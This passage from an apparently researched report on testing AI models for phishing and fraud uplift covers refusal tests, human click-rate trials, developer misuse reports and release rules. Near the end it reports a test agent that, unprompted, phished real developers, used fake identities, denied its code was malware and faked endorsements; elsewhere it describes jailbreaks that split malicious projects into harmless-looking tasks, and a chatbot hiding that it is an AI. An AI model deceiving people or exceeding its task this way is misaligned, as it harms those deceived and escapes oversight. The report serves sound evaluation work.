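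That seems right for a single generic email, but less so for large-scale fraud. Anthropic gives its top score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, if misuse would have severe consequences. Tailored emails like Hazell's mostly save the attacker labour, so a scoring scale for fraud would have to measure volume, perhaps as the number of usable messages an attacker can get before the provider closes the account.

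Anthropic reports in its system cards that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Opus 5, Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. On this scale, a critical jailbreak must give a large uplift across many kinds of cyberattack. A simple trick that made a model write scam letters every time would not qualify, so this finding is not evidence that the models resist phishing requests.

### Copies retrained to drop refusals

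A developer tests an open-weight model with the parameters it publishes, but anyone can then retrain a copy until it stops refusing and share that copy. Even if the original refused 99% of phishing requests in every test described above, a fraudster can use the retrained copy without a jailbreak.

Such copies are already in use. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, the two uncensored models gave highly actionable help in 22.5% of their answers. Franco's attackers were altered copies of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 32 billion and 27 billion parameters, running on local hardware. They found weaknesses in some of the best commercial models without a human expert. An open-weight model without refusals can therefore help a fraudster by writing the scam itself or by getting a stronger model to write it.

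The developer can't test every future copy, but before release it could remove the refusals from its own model and measure how well the result finds targets, writes tailored messages and keeps a conversation going with a victim. Anthropic's influence campaign test, which uses a variant with reduced harmlessness training, is a precedent. Because Anthropic keeps its parameters private, that variant represents what could happen if the safeguards failed, whereas people will actually use stripped versions of an open-weight model.

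Testers should compare the score with those of uncensored models that people can already download. Suppose the stripped model completes 90 of 100 phishing tasks. If the best downloadable model completes 88, releasing the new one gives fraudsters little they didn't have. If the best downloadable model completes 40, the release is a real gain for them, no matter how reliably the official version refuses.

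Developers could also measure how much time and money it takes to remove the refusals, and how much skill the model loses as a result. If a hobbyist can remove them in an afternoon with no loss of quality, the refusals protect people only from fraudsters who use the official version. Developers have to run these tests before publishing the model's parameters, because they can't recall them afterwards. Releasing a later version with better refusal training would not help, since fraudsters could keep using the old one.

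## Trials with human recipients

Chen and colleagues found that studies of AI phishing mainly judge whether a model's output looks like plausible phishing, and that fewer measure whether recipients click, disclose information or pay. Researchers who have sent AI-written messages to people report click rates from about 4% to more than 50%. Much of that variation comes from differences in who the recipients were, what they knew in advance and whether the researchers counted people or messages.

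### Twelve clicks from 108 older volunteers

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* paired its guardrail experiment with a trial of 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Reuters reporters had obtained several dozen scam emails from five chatbots and, with Heiding, picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Each volunteer received one to three of them. Every email contained a unique link to a page explaining the study, so the researchers could see who clicked.

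Twelve people each clicked once. The last column of the table gives a 95% Wilson interval, a range of plausible true rates that suits small samples.

| Chatbot | Emails sent | Clicks | Share of emails clicked | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% | 4.5% to 16.4% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% | 1.2% to 10.1% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% | 0.8% to 21.8% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
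| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 10.4% |

The rows add up to 269 emails, although the paper gives the total as 268, a difference too small to affect the results. Twelve of the 108 people clicked, which is 11%, with a 95% interval of about 6.5% to 18.4%. The click rate per email was about 4.5%.

The interval accounts only for chance variation, and the study's design could also have raised or lowered the rate. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and got several emails within a few days, so Heiding and Lermen think they may have been warier than usual. Reuters acknowledges that choosing the most persuasive emails may have raised the rate. A criminal would choose them too, but the result applies to the best of several dozen emails, not a typical one.

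### Counting people and counting messages

Reuters reported the 11% shortly before citing Proofpoint, a security firm whose clients send simulated phishing emails to their own employees. In 2024, 5.8% of the millions of emails they sent succeeded. A reader could easily conclude that the chatbots' emails worked about twice as well as ordinary test emails.

But the 11% is a share of people, and the 5.8% is a share of messages. The volunteers received about 2.5 emails each, which gave them more than one chance to click. They clicked on 4.5% of messages, slightly below Proofpoint's figure.

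Proofpoint's per-email figure can also be converted to a per-person one. If each email had a 5.8% chance of getting a click and each person received 2.5 emails, about 14% of people would click at least once, compared with 11% in the trial. This comparison can't establish whether the AI-written emails were better or worse at getting clicks, because Proofpoint's figure comes from employees at work and the trial's from older people at home.

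### Why the trial can't rank the chatbots

Meta AI's emails got eight clicks and ChatGPT's got none, but this difference could be due to chance. If the eight clicks had fallen at random among the two chatbots' 124 emails, all eight would have landed on Meta AI's emails about 8% of the time. If every chatbot's emails had the same 4.5% click rate, ChatGPT's 33 emails would get no clicks about 22% of the time.

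The trial's main problem is that it used only nine emails, which a larger sample of recipients would not have solved. With five chatbots in the trial, at least one must have written only a single email, so its result could reflect the topic as much as the chatbot. One of Meta AI's successful emails offered older people a discount on groceries and household services. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked on it told Reuters that he couldn't explain why and didn't really need a discount. He might also have clicked if another chatbot had written about the same discount. Reuters says the study was not meant to compare the chatbots.

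The trial also can't measure uplift, because nobody sent the volunteers human-written scam emails for comparison. The chatbots' emails caught 11% of the volunteers. If human-written emails would have caught just as many, the chatbots saved the attacker some writing but didn't make the fraud more persuasive. They made it much more persuasive if human-written emails would have caught only 3%.

Adding a control group would have required many more volunteers. A trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 5.5% to 11%.

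### AI-written emails against expert ones

Heiding had led two earlier trials that did include emails written by people. In the first, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 112 participants received emails written by GPT-4, by people, or by both. GPT-4's emails had click rates of up to 44%, while emails that people wrote using psychological techniques reached 79%.

The gap had apparently closed by the second trial. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 experiment with 101 people recruited mostly around universities. An AI agent built on GPT-4o searched the web for information about each target, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the resulting profile into an email. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups.

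| Emails | People | Clicked | Share of people who clicked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary spam, lightly edited | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| Written by AI | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by people | 25 | 14 | 56% |

The paper's text gives the last two groups as 25 and 26 people, but the published percentages fit only if the groups had 26 and 25, so the counts here follow the percentages.

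Heiding and colleagues conclude that the AI performed on par with the experts, but with groups this small, the true difference could be almost 28 percentage points in either direction. The experts' score also benefited from a formatting error that expanded the link in 11 of their 24 emails. Recipients clicked the link in eight of those 11 emails (72%), but in only five of the other 13 (38%). Thirteen emails are too few to tell whether, without the error, the AI would have beaten the experts or they would still have matched it.

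The contrast with ordinary spam is much clearer, but the emails differed in personalisation as well as writing. The spam was nearly generic, while the AI's emails referred to the recipient's own projects and interests. About 40% of the people who received AI-written emails said that the personalisation made them trust the message, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the spam group. The advantage may have come more from the research into each target than from the quality of the writing. An attacker could get the same advantage without AI, but it would take much more labour. When two of the researchers did the work by hand for four targets, it took about 34 minutes per target, while the automated system needed no human time and cost about four cents per email.

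The 54% is also a poor guide to how often people in general would click. The participants had signed up for "targeted marketing emails" in return for a $5 gift card or donation, and had told the researchers their affiliation and field of work, which the AI agent then used. They had reason to expect relevant emails from strangers. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 industry report that gives click rates of up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing operations and roughly 12% for traditional campaigns, the same two percentages as in this trial. If the figures come from the trial, a result from about 50 people is being cited as a click rate for criminal phishing.

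Not every click leads to a loss, so Heiding and colleagues had to guess how often one leads to a payment to estimate profits. They used the rates at which clicks on legitimate marketing lead to sales, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9% depending on the industry. At a 54% click rate, a thousand emails would produce between 3 and 43 paying victims. The uncertainty about what happens after the click is larger than any difference between the AI and the experts.

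### What personal details add

A much larger trial separated the effect of personalisation from that of authorship. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a USENIX Security Symposium paper, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They started with only email addresses, and a program searched the web for each one and downloaded the first five results. Language models then extracted the relevant facts, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender from a set of invented identities and composed the email.

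The researchers found public information about 4,010 of the employees. Most of them received a personalised email from the AI, and a random 100 received one from a senior security researcher, who spent five minutes on research and two on writing. The employees without public information received a generic email, either a password-reset scam adapted from the university's earlier training or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

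| Emails | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Share of delivered emails clicked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper's 10.0% rate for the first row is a share of the emails sent, while its other three rates are shares of the emails delivered.

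Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by AI "almost triples" the click rate. The increase may partly reflect differences between the recipients, because everyone who received a personalised email had public information online and most of those who received a generic one did not. An address that appears nowhere on the web may belong to someone who rarely reads their university email. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

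| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, AI | Generic, person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Low | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| High | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Averaged over the three groups with public information, the click rate was 10.4% for the personalised emails, 6.8% for the AI's generic email and 4.9% for the human-written one. Personalisation therefore multiplied the click rate by roughly one and a half to two among comparable people. This estimate is approximate because each generic figure for those groups is based on about 100 people. The email's subject also matters, because a survey invitation and a password reset appeal to different worries.

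Personalisation made hardly any difference among the people with the most public information. Czybik and colleagues examined the emails to find out why and found that the model paraphrased more and strayed from the facts when given a longer profile. When given only two or three facts about someone, it included them in the email. This explanation is plausible, although some of the differences they measured were tiny. A better model might make good use of a long profile, and personalisation could then make phishing more effective against these people too.

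The human researcher did more than twice as well as the AI, which seems to contradict the 2024 trial. But this trial used small open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, running on the researchers' own hardware. They chose these for privacy and because a cautious criminal might do the same. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles. So the 10.4% comes from a weaker attack than the best available. The preprint of the 2024 trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), predicted that models would soon surpass human experts at deception, and a trial of small models can't test that.

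A fraudster may care more about the time and money spent per click than about the click rate. The human researcher spent about 29 minutes on each click. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click, and the system could have written to ten times as many people with no extra human effort.

The university had put the sending server on its spam filter's list of approved senders. This would normally make a trial look more successful than a real attack, but it probably made little difference here. When the researchers ran 3,949 of the emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one.

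### Emails from inside the organisation

People are more likely to trust a message from a colleague. In lateral phishing, an attacker takes over one account in an organisation and uses it to write to others there. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, simulated this at an American university with about 9,000 employees, including student workers. They compared emails written by a language model with emails by communications professionals, and recorded who opened them, who clicked and who entered login details.

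Overall, the model's emails were as effective as the professionals'. The two did about equally well when the message appeared to come from a supervisor, one of the most effective scenarios, but the model did significantly better with a message tied to current events at the university. Student workers were the group most likely to click and to enter their details. In a questionnaire, 34 employees who had entered their details mentioned the sender's identity, the relevance of the message and its urgency as reasons.

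This trial recorded login details, which makes it more informative than one that stops at the click, since many phishers want passwords. It also has a proper human control, but it used only a handful of email templates. With thousands of recipients, researchers can measure very precisely how well each template works, but they can learn much less about the writers in general from so few templates. For example, testing on 9,000 recipients would not correct for one professional happening to choose a dull subject line.

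Click rates also vary between organisations. Czybik and colleagues mention another large trial in which AI-written emails got click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. That is several times the rate they found in Braunschweig. A single click rate reported for a model would therefore mostly reflect where the developer ran the trial.

### Trust built over a week

Email trials don't cover frauds that depend on conversation, such as phone scams and romance baiting. Chen and colleagues describe experiments with AI-generated phone calls in which about half of the people disclosed sensitive information, including a third of them despite a clear warning. Romance baiting takes much longer, because the scammer befriends or courts the victim over weeks of messages before steering them into a fake investment.

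In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested whether a model could befriend people as a scammer would. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and involved chatting with two people on WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and planning. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. Thirty-two people started the main study and 22 finished.

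Instant replies in perfect paragraphs would have revealed that the agent was a chatbot, so the researchers built software around the model to disguise it. The software delayed replies, split long messages into short bursts, added typos and kept the agent offline at night. If a participant went quiet, the software assessed whether a friendly message would seem natural. An excuse such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today" was enough when the agent forgot someone's name.

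At the end of the week, participants rated the AI higher than the human partner on emotional trust, connection and overall trust. The AI's lead on two other scales, including reliability, was small enough to be due to chance. Each partner also asked the participant to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a fake investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (four people).

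Every participant received both requests, so how easily chance could explain that gap depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human partners' app also installed the AI's, a standard test gives a probability of about 3% that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If none of them did, the probability is about 18%. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle game with a different pretext. Some participants may have preferred the productivity app.

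The human partners were also a weak benchmark. They were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular work, whereas real scammers may have months of practice. The AI was always attentive, and one participant described it as "a very good listener". Participants sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Part of its advantage may therefore have come from availability more than skill, though availability would be just as useful to a criminal.

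In the same paper, Gressel and colleagues tested two guardrails that might have stopped the agent. The first was honesty about being an AI. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the agent's instructions, which told it not to reveal that it was an AI. They asked each model directly whether it was one, in five ways, 20 times each. The models did not admit it in any of their 300 answers.

The second was filtering. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, stopping before any request for money, and ran them through three companies' content filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had caught 97.6% of similar synthetic conversations about tax scams, which tend to be urgent and threatening. It flagged only 2% of the romance-baiting ones, all because it misclassified harmless messages. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8%, also all by mistake, including one case where it classified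 a compliment about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Each filter judged one message at a time, and almost every message in this kind of fraud is harmless on its own.

### Consent and wariness

Researchers can't defraud people for an experiment, and every way around this changes the result. If participants know exactly what is coming, they look for it. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people evaluated phishing messages they knew were simulated, written with four increasing amounts of workplace information. This let the researchers study which details made a message believable and which made it suspicious, without deceiving anyone. But the study measured only people's judgments of the messages and was not meant to estimate how many would fall for a real attack.

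Other researchers hide part of the purpose. The students and staff in the 2024 trial agreed to receive emails but didn't know that the researchers would track their clicks. An ethics board approved this, and the researchers explained everything afterwards. Partial disclosure can still make people more or less likely to click. In the 2023 trial, the emails had a footer that could reveal the study. The researchers noted that students who spotted it might have ignored the email because they didn't care about the research, or clicked because they knew it was safe.

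The Braunschweig trial took a third approach and ran without individual consent. It was part of the university's mandatory phishing training, which the administration and the staff council had approved. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content. They also had to warn everyone a week beforehand that phishing emails were coming, so the click rates are probably lower than in a real attack. A test of uplift depends on comparing the groups, and the warning shouldn't much distort that comparison because every group received it.

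Trials of longer frauds raise harder ethical problems. In the romance-baiting study, software monitored the chats for signs of distress and a research assistant reviewed them twice a day. The researchers also limited the experiment to a week, partly to prevent emotional attachment. One participant still said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." A trial that ran for months and asked for real money would be more realistic, but no ethics board should approve it.

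### Fitting a trial into a release schedule

It is unclear whether any developer runs trials with human recipients before releasing a model. The fraud-related results described above from the system cards for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra concern the models' behaviour, not people's reactions to what the models write.

Time is one obstacle to running these trials before release. The Braunschweig trial took about four weeks from the first warning to the final explanation, not counting the time needed to get approval from data protection officers, the security office and the staff council. Anthropic's recent releases have come about two months apart. A trial started when a model was nearly finished could easily delay its release, and one started earlier would test a version that the company later changed.

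These trials also need many recipients. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model writes more effective phishing emails than its last one, whose emails had a click rate of 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%, the developer would need about 3,800 recipients for each model. A rise that small still matters, because it would mean 20,000 more clicks in a campaign of a million emails.

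Proofpoint's figures show that companies already send test emails on that scale. A developer could write a few hundred messages with each model, add some written by people, and have a training provider distribute them at random among employees who were already due a phishing exercise. The provider would need only the texts, so the developer wouldn't have to share the unreleased model. Using hundreds of messages would also avoid judging a model or a human writer by one or two templates.

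A developer could run such a trial once a year, rather than before every release, to check whether a grader model's ratings of persuasiveness predict which emails people click on. If they do, the grader could score new models in an afternoon, at least until the models began to write in ways the last trial hadn't covered.

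## Recorded misuse and incidents

AI developers are the main source of evidence on how criminals use their models, since they monitor their own services and publish some of the abuse they find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported phishing or scams in 2025 and 2026. Trials with volunteers show only how people react to messages that researchers chose to send.

### What the models did for the criminals

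OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam called "Date Bait" that very likely originated in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media ads for a fake dating agency, which they aimed at Indonesian men interested in topics such as golf and yachts. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram. There, workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing each victim to pay for a series of "missions". Finally, the scammers invented one more large fee, which they called the "kill", and blocked the victim.

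The operation also used ChatGPT for office work, including translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and writing daily reports that estimated how much each victim could still pay. Some users described themselves to ChatGPT as scam workers, for example by giving "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice.

OpenAI banned the accounts, but it mentions no refusals in this case and doesn't explain how it found the network. It is more open about a second Cambodian operation, which ran investment, romance, gambling and police impersonation scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, then banned the accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities.

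Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that an Iranian attacker used free Claude accounts to build malware and a phishing portal aimed at people in Iran. One page imitated an antivirus company's login and sent the captured passwords to the attacker through Telegram. The report includes a refusal rate, which is rare for a real case. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious, but it refused less consistently when the attacker split the project into web development tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to update its safeguards.

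A 90% refusal rate on openly malicious requests would look respectable in a system card, but the attacker still got the portal. The UK AI Security Institute found the same weakness when it split frauds into harmless-sounding prompts, and in this case a real attacker exploited it.

Some attackers use models to choose victims before writing any phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who asked models for detailed organisation charts of large companies' finance, security and personnel departments, which help them tailor phishing messages to people with valuable access. SecurityBrief UK reported another Google case, in which a group used Gemini to search for email addresses and account credentials. Google later saw phishing attempts against the same accounts, with a focus on Ukraine and the defence sector, and disabled the assets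 involved.

Developers can seldom connect a conversation directly to an attack. In a case OpenAI called "Silver Lining Playbook", users probably in China had ChatGPT draft flattering emails offering paid consulting work to American officials and policy analysts. OpenAI could not determine whether the users sent them.

The most automated phishing operation in these reports belonged to a Russian espionage group. Anthropic found that the group's AI workflows researched and registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the phishing emails and monitored for successful break-ins. The human operator mainly stepped in to refine the instructions. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies. It warns that the cases it publishes are its most notable and novel and "aren't typical misuse".

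### Inside the scam compounds

Former workers at scam compounds can describe chatbot uses that the developer may never have noticed. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who says he was abducted after accepting a job in Bangkok, told Reuters he was forced to work for four months in a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border. Insurance Journal republished the Reuters story as *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025).

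Okindo posed as a wealthy investor and wrote to American estate agents he found on property websites. His bosses expected him to persuade at least two of them a day to deposit money in a fake cryptocurrency investment, and beat workers who missed their targets. He said many of the hundreds of workers in the room used the free version of ChatGPT. It helped him sound like a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer. When an agent quizzed him about cryptocurrency or local house prices, he pasted the question into ChatGPT and sent back a version of the answer.

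Reuters could not verify every detail of Okindo's account, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds, and his story broadly matched those of about a dozen other forced workers. A Burmese man who had worked in a different compound told Reuters that ChatGPT let him court dozens of people at once with poems and flirtatious messages. OpenAI declined to comment on the account beyond a general statement about its work against scams.

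Refusal training could do little about much of this work, because asking about house prices in Alabama or how to make a sentence sound more Texan is harmless. The fraud was in the script the bosses had supplied, which did not have to appear in any request to ChatGPT.

Some scammers reach the models through other companies' software. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), based on an investigation with the Associated Press, found that a group of opaque companies had built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into software for scam operations. This could make monitoring harder, because what looks to a model's developer like one business customer may be hundreds of scammers.

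### What a count of detected cases leaves out

The threat reports show that criminals use commercial chatbots for fraud and which tasks they use them for. The reports can't show how common this is, because they include only the misuse that a company detected and chose to publish. If a developer bans 200 accounts for scams one year and 400 the next, misuse may have doubled, but the developer may also have doubled its users or become twice as good at finding scammers.

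*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year, and reported an 8.6% decrease in phishing between the first and second halves of the period. But the study included only accounts whose activity was known in enough detail to classify, and all of them had broken Anthropic's cyber rules, so it may have missed romance scammers who never used malware. The decrease is therefore poor evidence that criminals are losing interest in AI-written phishing.

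According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. That ratio could be too high, because people who paste in a suspicious message and ask whether it is a scam are easy to count, while scammers have good reason to hide what they are doing. If OpenAI recognised only one in five scam uses, a measured ratio of three scam checks to one scam use would really be three to five.

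The companies also have an interest in describing abuse that they stopped. They do admit failures. For example, Anthropic says that in one surveillance case Claude complied across many sessions without intervention. But outsiders can't check how many similar cases went unnoticed. They also can't conclude much from Anthropic's statement that none of the misuse in its September report involved its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Those models may have better safeguards, or they may have had fewer users and less time on the market.

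How much victims lost is also uncertain. OpenAI thinks Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify their figures. It also thinks the targeted ads did much to bring in victims, so the losses don't measure what ChatGPT contributed.

Outside investigators, by contrast, can see a fraudulent message and perhaps the stolen money, but the text rarely reveals which model wrote it, if any did. Google Threat Intelligence Group had trouble identifying the model even from a piece of attack code, which offers far more clues than a three-line fake parcel notice. Its analysts concluded from the code's textbook style and an invented severity score that an AI model had helped write it, but they could say only that they didn't believe the model was Gemini.

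### Whether writing was the bottleneck

Because the records can't measure how much harm the models add, people disagree about how much weight to give tests of the models. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that developers and researchers infer too much from what a model can do, because risk also depends on how often attackers adopt a technique and how much damage it does. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that cuts their costs, lets them reach many more victims, requires little skill or helps them evade defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it lets more people become attackers.

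Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example of a capability that seemed to matter less than expected. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though AI-written emails are cheap and easy to produce and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. They reason that if losing free domains hurt phishers more than AI writing helped them, writing was probably not what had been holding phishers back.

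Cormac Herley argues that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Tests of how convincing a model's emails are may therefore measure something that scammers don't want.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's experiment on hacking assistance shows how much a capability score and a risk assessment can differ. Three leading models of the time complied with 90% to 99% of neutrally worded technical requests and answered 33% to 55% of them correctly. The researchers still rated the risk as moderate, because the help saved attackers only some time and was of little use to complete novices. The same models had complied with only 8% to 34% of the blunt requests in an existing benchmark, so a compliance rate can make models look safer than they are.

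The best reply applies their criteria to frauds that depend on conversation. A bulk phishing email takes an hour to write and goes to a million people, so automating the writing saves almost nothing. A romance or investment scam, however, needs weeks of messages to each victim. The researchers who ran the week-long romance-baiting experiment also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds. According to Frank on Fraud (2025), they found that about 87% of the workers spent their days on repetitive text conversations. Writing therefore makes up most of these operations' labour costs.

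Models have also made it easier to scam people in a language the scammer doesn't speak well. In a scam that OpenAI calls "False Witness", fake lawyers offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier frauds. The scammers most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, including requests for replies in "American English". TechRepublic's *Southeast Asia Scam Compounds Turn AI Into a Cybersecurity Threat* summarises a United Nations brief that lists multilingual chatbots and automated outreach among the tools of organised crime in Southeast Asia.

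Herley's argument for crude emails is also weaker when replies cost less to answer. Suppose a convincing email draws 1,000 replies, and ten of those people eventually pay $300 each. If answering each reply costs $5 in labour, the scammer spends $5,000 to collect $3,000. A crude email that draws 50 replies, including eight of the ten who would pay, costs $250 to follow up and brings in $2,400, so it is the better choice. If a model can handle each reply for ten cents, the convincing email costs $100 to follow up and becomes the more profitable one.

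Newer crime figures don't settle the dispute. The FBI says generative AI has made phishing much worse, and Reuters reports that phishing complaints from Americans aged 60 and over rose more than eightfold in 2024. But complaints don't record whether a model wrote the message, and such a large increase in one year may partly reflect changes in how people report fraud.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow for much of this reply. They acknowledge that criminals may be adopting the technology gradually, mention long investment scams as a possible use, and recommend adding economic measures to tests. Their argument is strongest against tests that ask only for a single persuasive email. The Russian group's workflows weaken the argument even against those tests, because AI did the domain registration and server work that had seemed to be the real obstacle.

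### Phishing that nobody requested

In all of these cases, a person wanted to deceive someone, but in July 2026, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) turned to deception on their own. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

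The most serious activity came from an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5. It searched the code-sharing site GitHub and seems to have mistaken a real project for part of the challenge. It submitted malicious code to the project, endorsed the change from a second fake account, and emailed both maintainers under invented identities. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent decided to use "spear-phishing" and sent targeted emails with malicious content. When a member of the public warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it and timed another endorsement to look like independent feedback.

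It is therefore well established that the agent sent phishing emails to real people and that the emails failed. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that AISI has also begun scanning about 40,000 older test runs for similar behaviour.

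The setup made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

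The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The nine runs don't give a phishing rate for Mythos 5, because the actions were of several kinds and most were part of one agent's sustained effort. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left on GitHub.

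AISI had set a legitimate task, and the agent chose phishing as a way to complete it. Tests that check whether a model refuses harmful requests would miss this behaviour, because a model could refuse every phishing request and still write a phishing email when it gets stuck on another task. The agent tests in system cards have the same gap where the assigned task is itself harmful.

The incident suggests that framing matters a lot in whether a model refuses to help with social engineering. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, and The Record reports that this summariser appeared to refuse, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering. The smaller model seems to have treated the plan as a harmful request, while Mythos 5 was carrying it out as a step in its own work.

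To test for this, a developer could give agents difficult but legitimate tasks on a closed network with simulated colleagues and strangers. An agent might have to retrieve a file from the account of someone on holiday, where the quickest way is to email the help desk in that person's name. The tester would count the runs in which the agent deceived anyone. Some tasks would have no honest solution, since AISI believes that near-impossible tasks push models towards deception. The test would need many runs, because if an agent resorted to phishing in one run out of 50, a test of 20 runs would miss it about two times in three.

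## What laws, codes and company policies require before release

None of the main rules on releasing AI models explicitly requires developers to test for phishing. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice address much larger harms. A Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical pass marks for refusals but includes fraud only as one of many kinds of illegal content. In the United States, several companies also let a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models under voluntary national security agreements. The last three rows of the table are bills that were before Congress in December 2026, and their treatment of fraud is still unclear.

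| Instrument | Testing before release | Phishing or fraud | Pass mark | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by release | Only theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, on a catastrophic scale | None | The attorney general enforces; no official test |
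| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, for systemic risks | Not named; large-scale manipulation might include some | Each developer sets its own | Outside evaluators in most cases; the EU's AI Office receives a report |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Sets tests that support the registration of public services | Not named; covered as "other" illegal content | 90% safe answers; 95% refusals in a reference appendix | The developer; authorities and outside testers can use the same methods |
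| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | Yes | Not mentioned | None | CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Risk assessments and independent audits | Unclear | No binding federal safety standards | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act (proposal) | Yes, with approval needed for release | Unclear | Unclear | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (proposal) | Yes, with government evaluators inside companies | Unclear | Unclear | New regulator in the Commerce Department |

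### California's billion-dollar threshold

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card.

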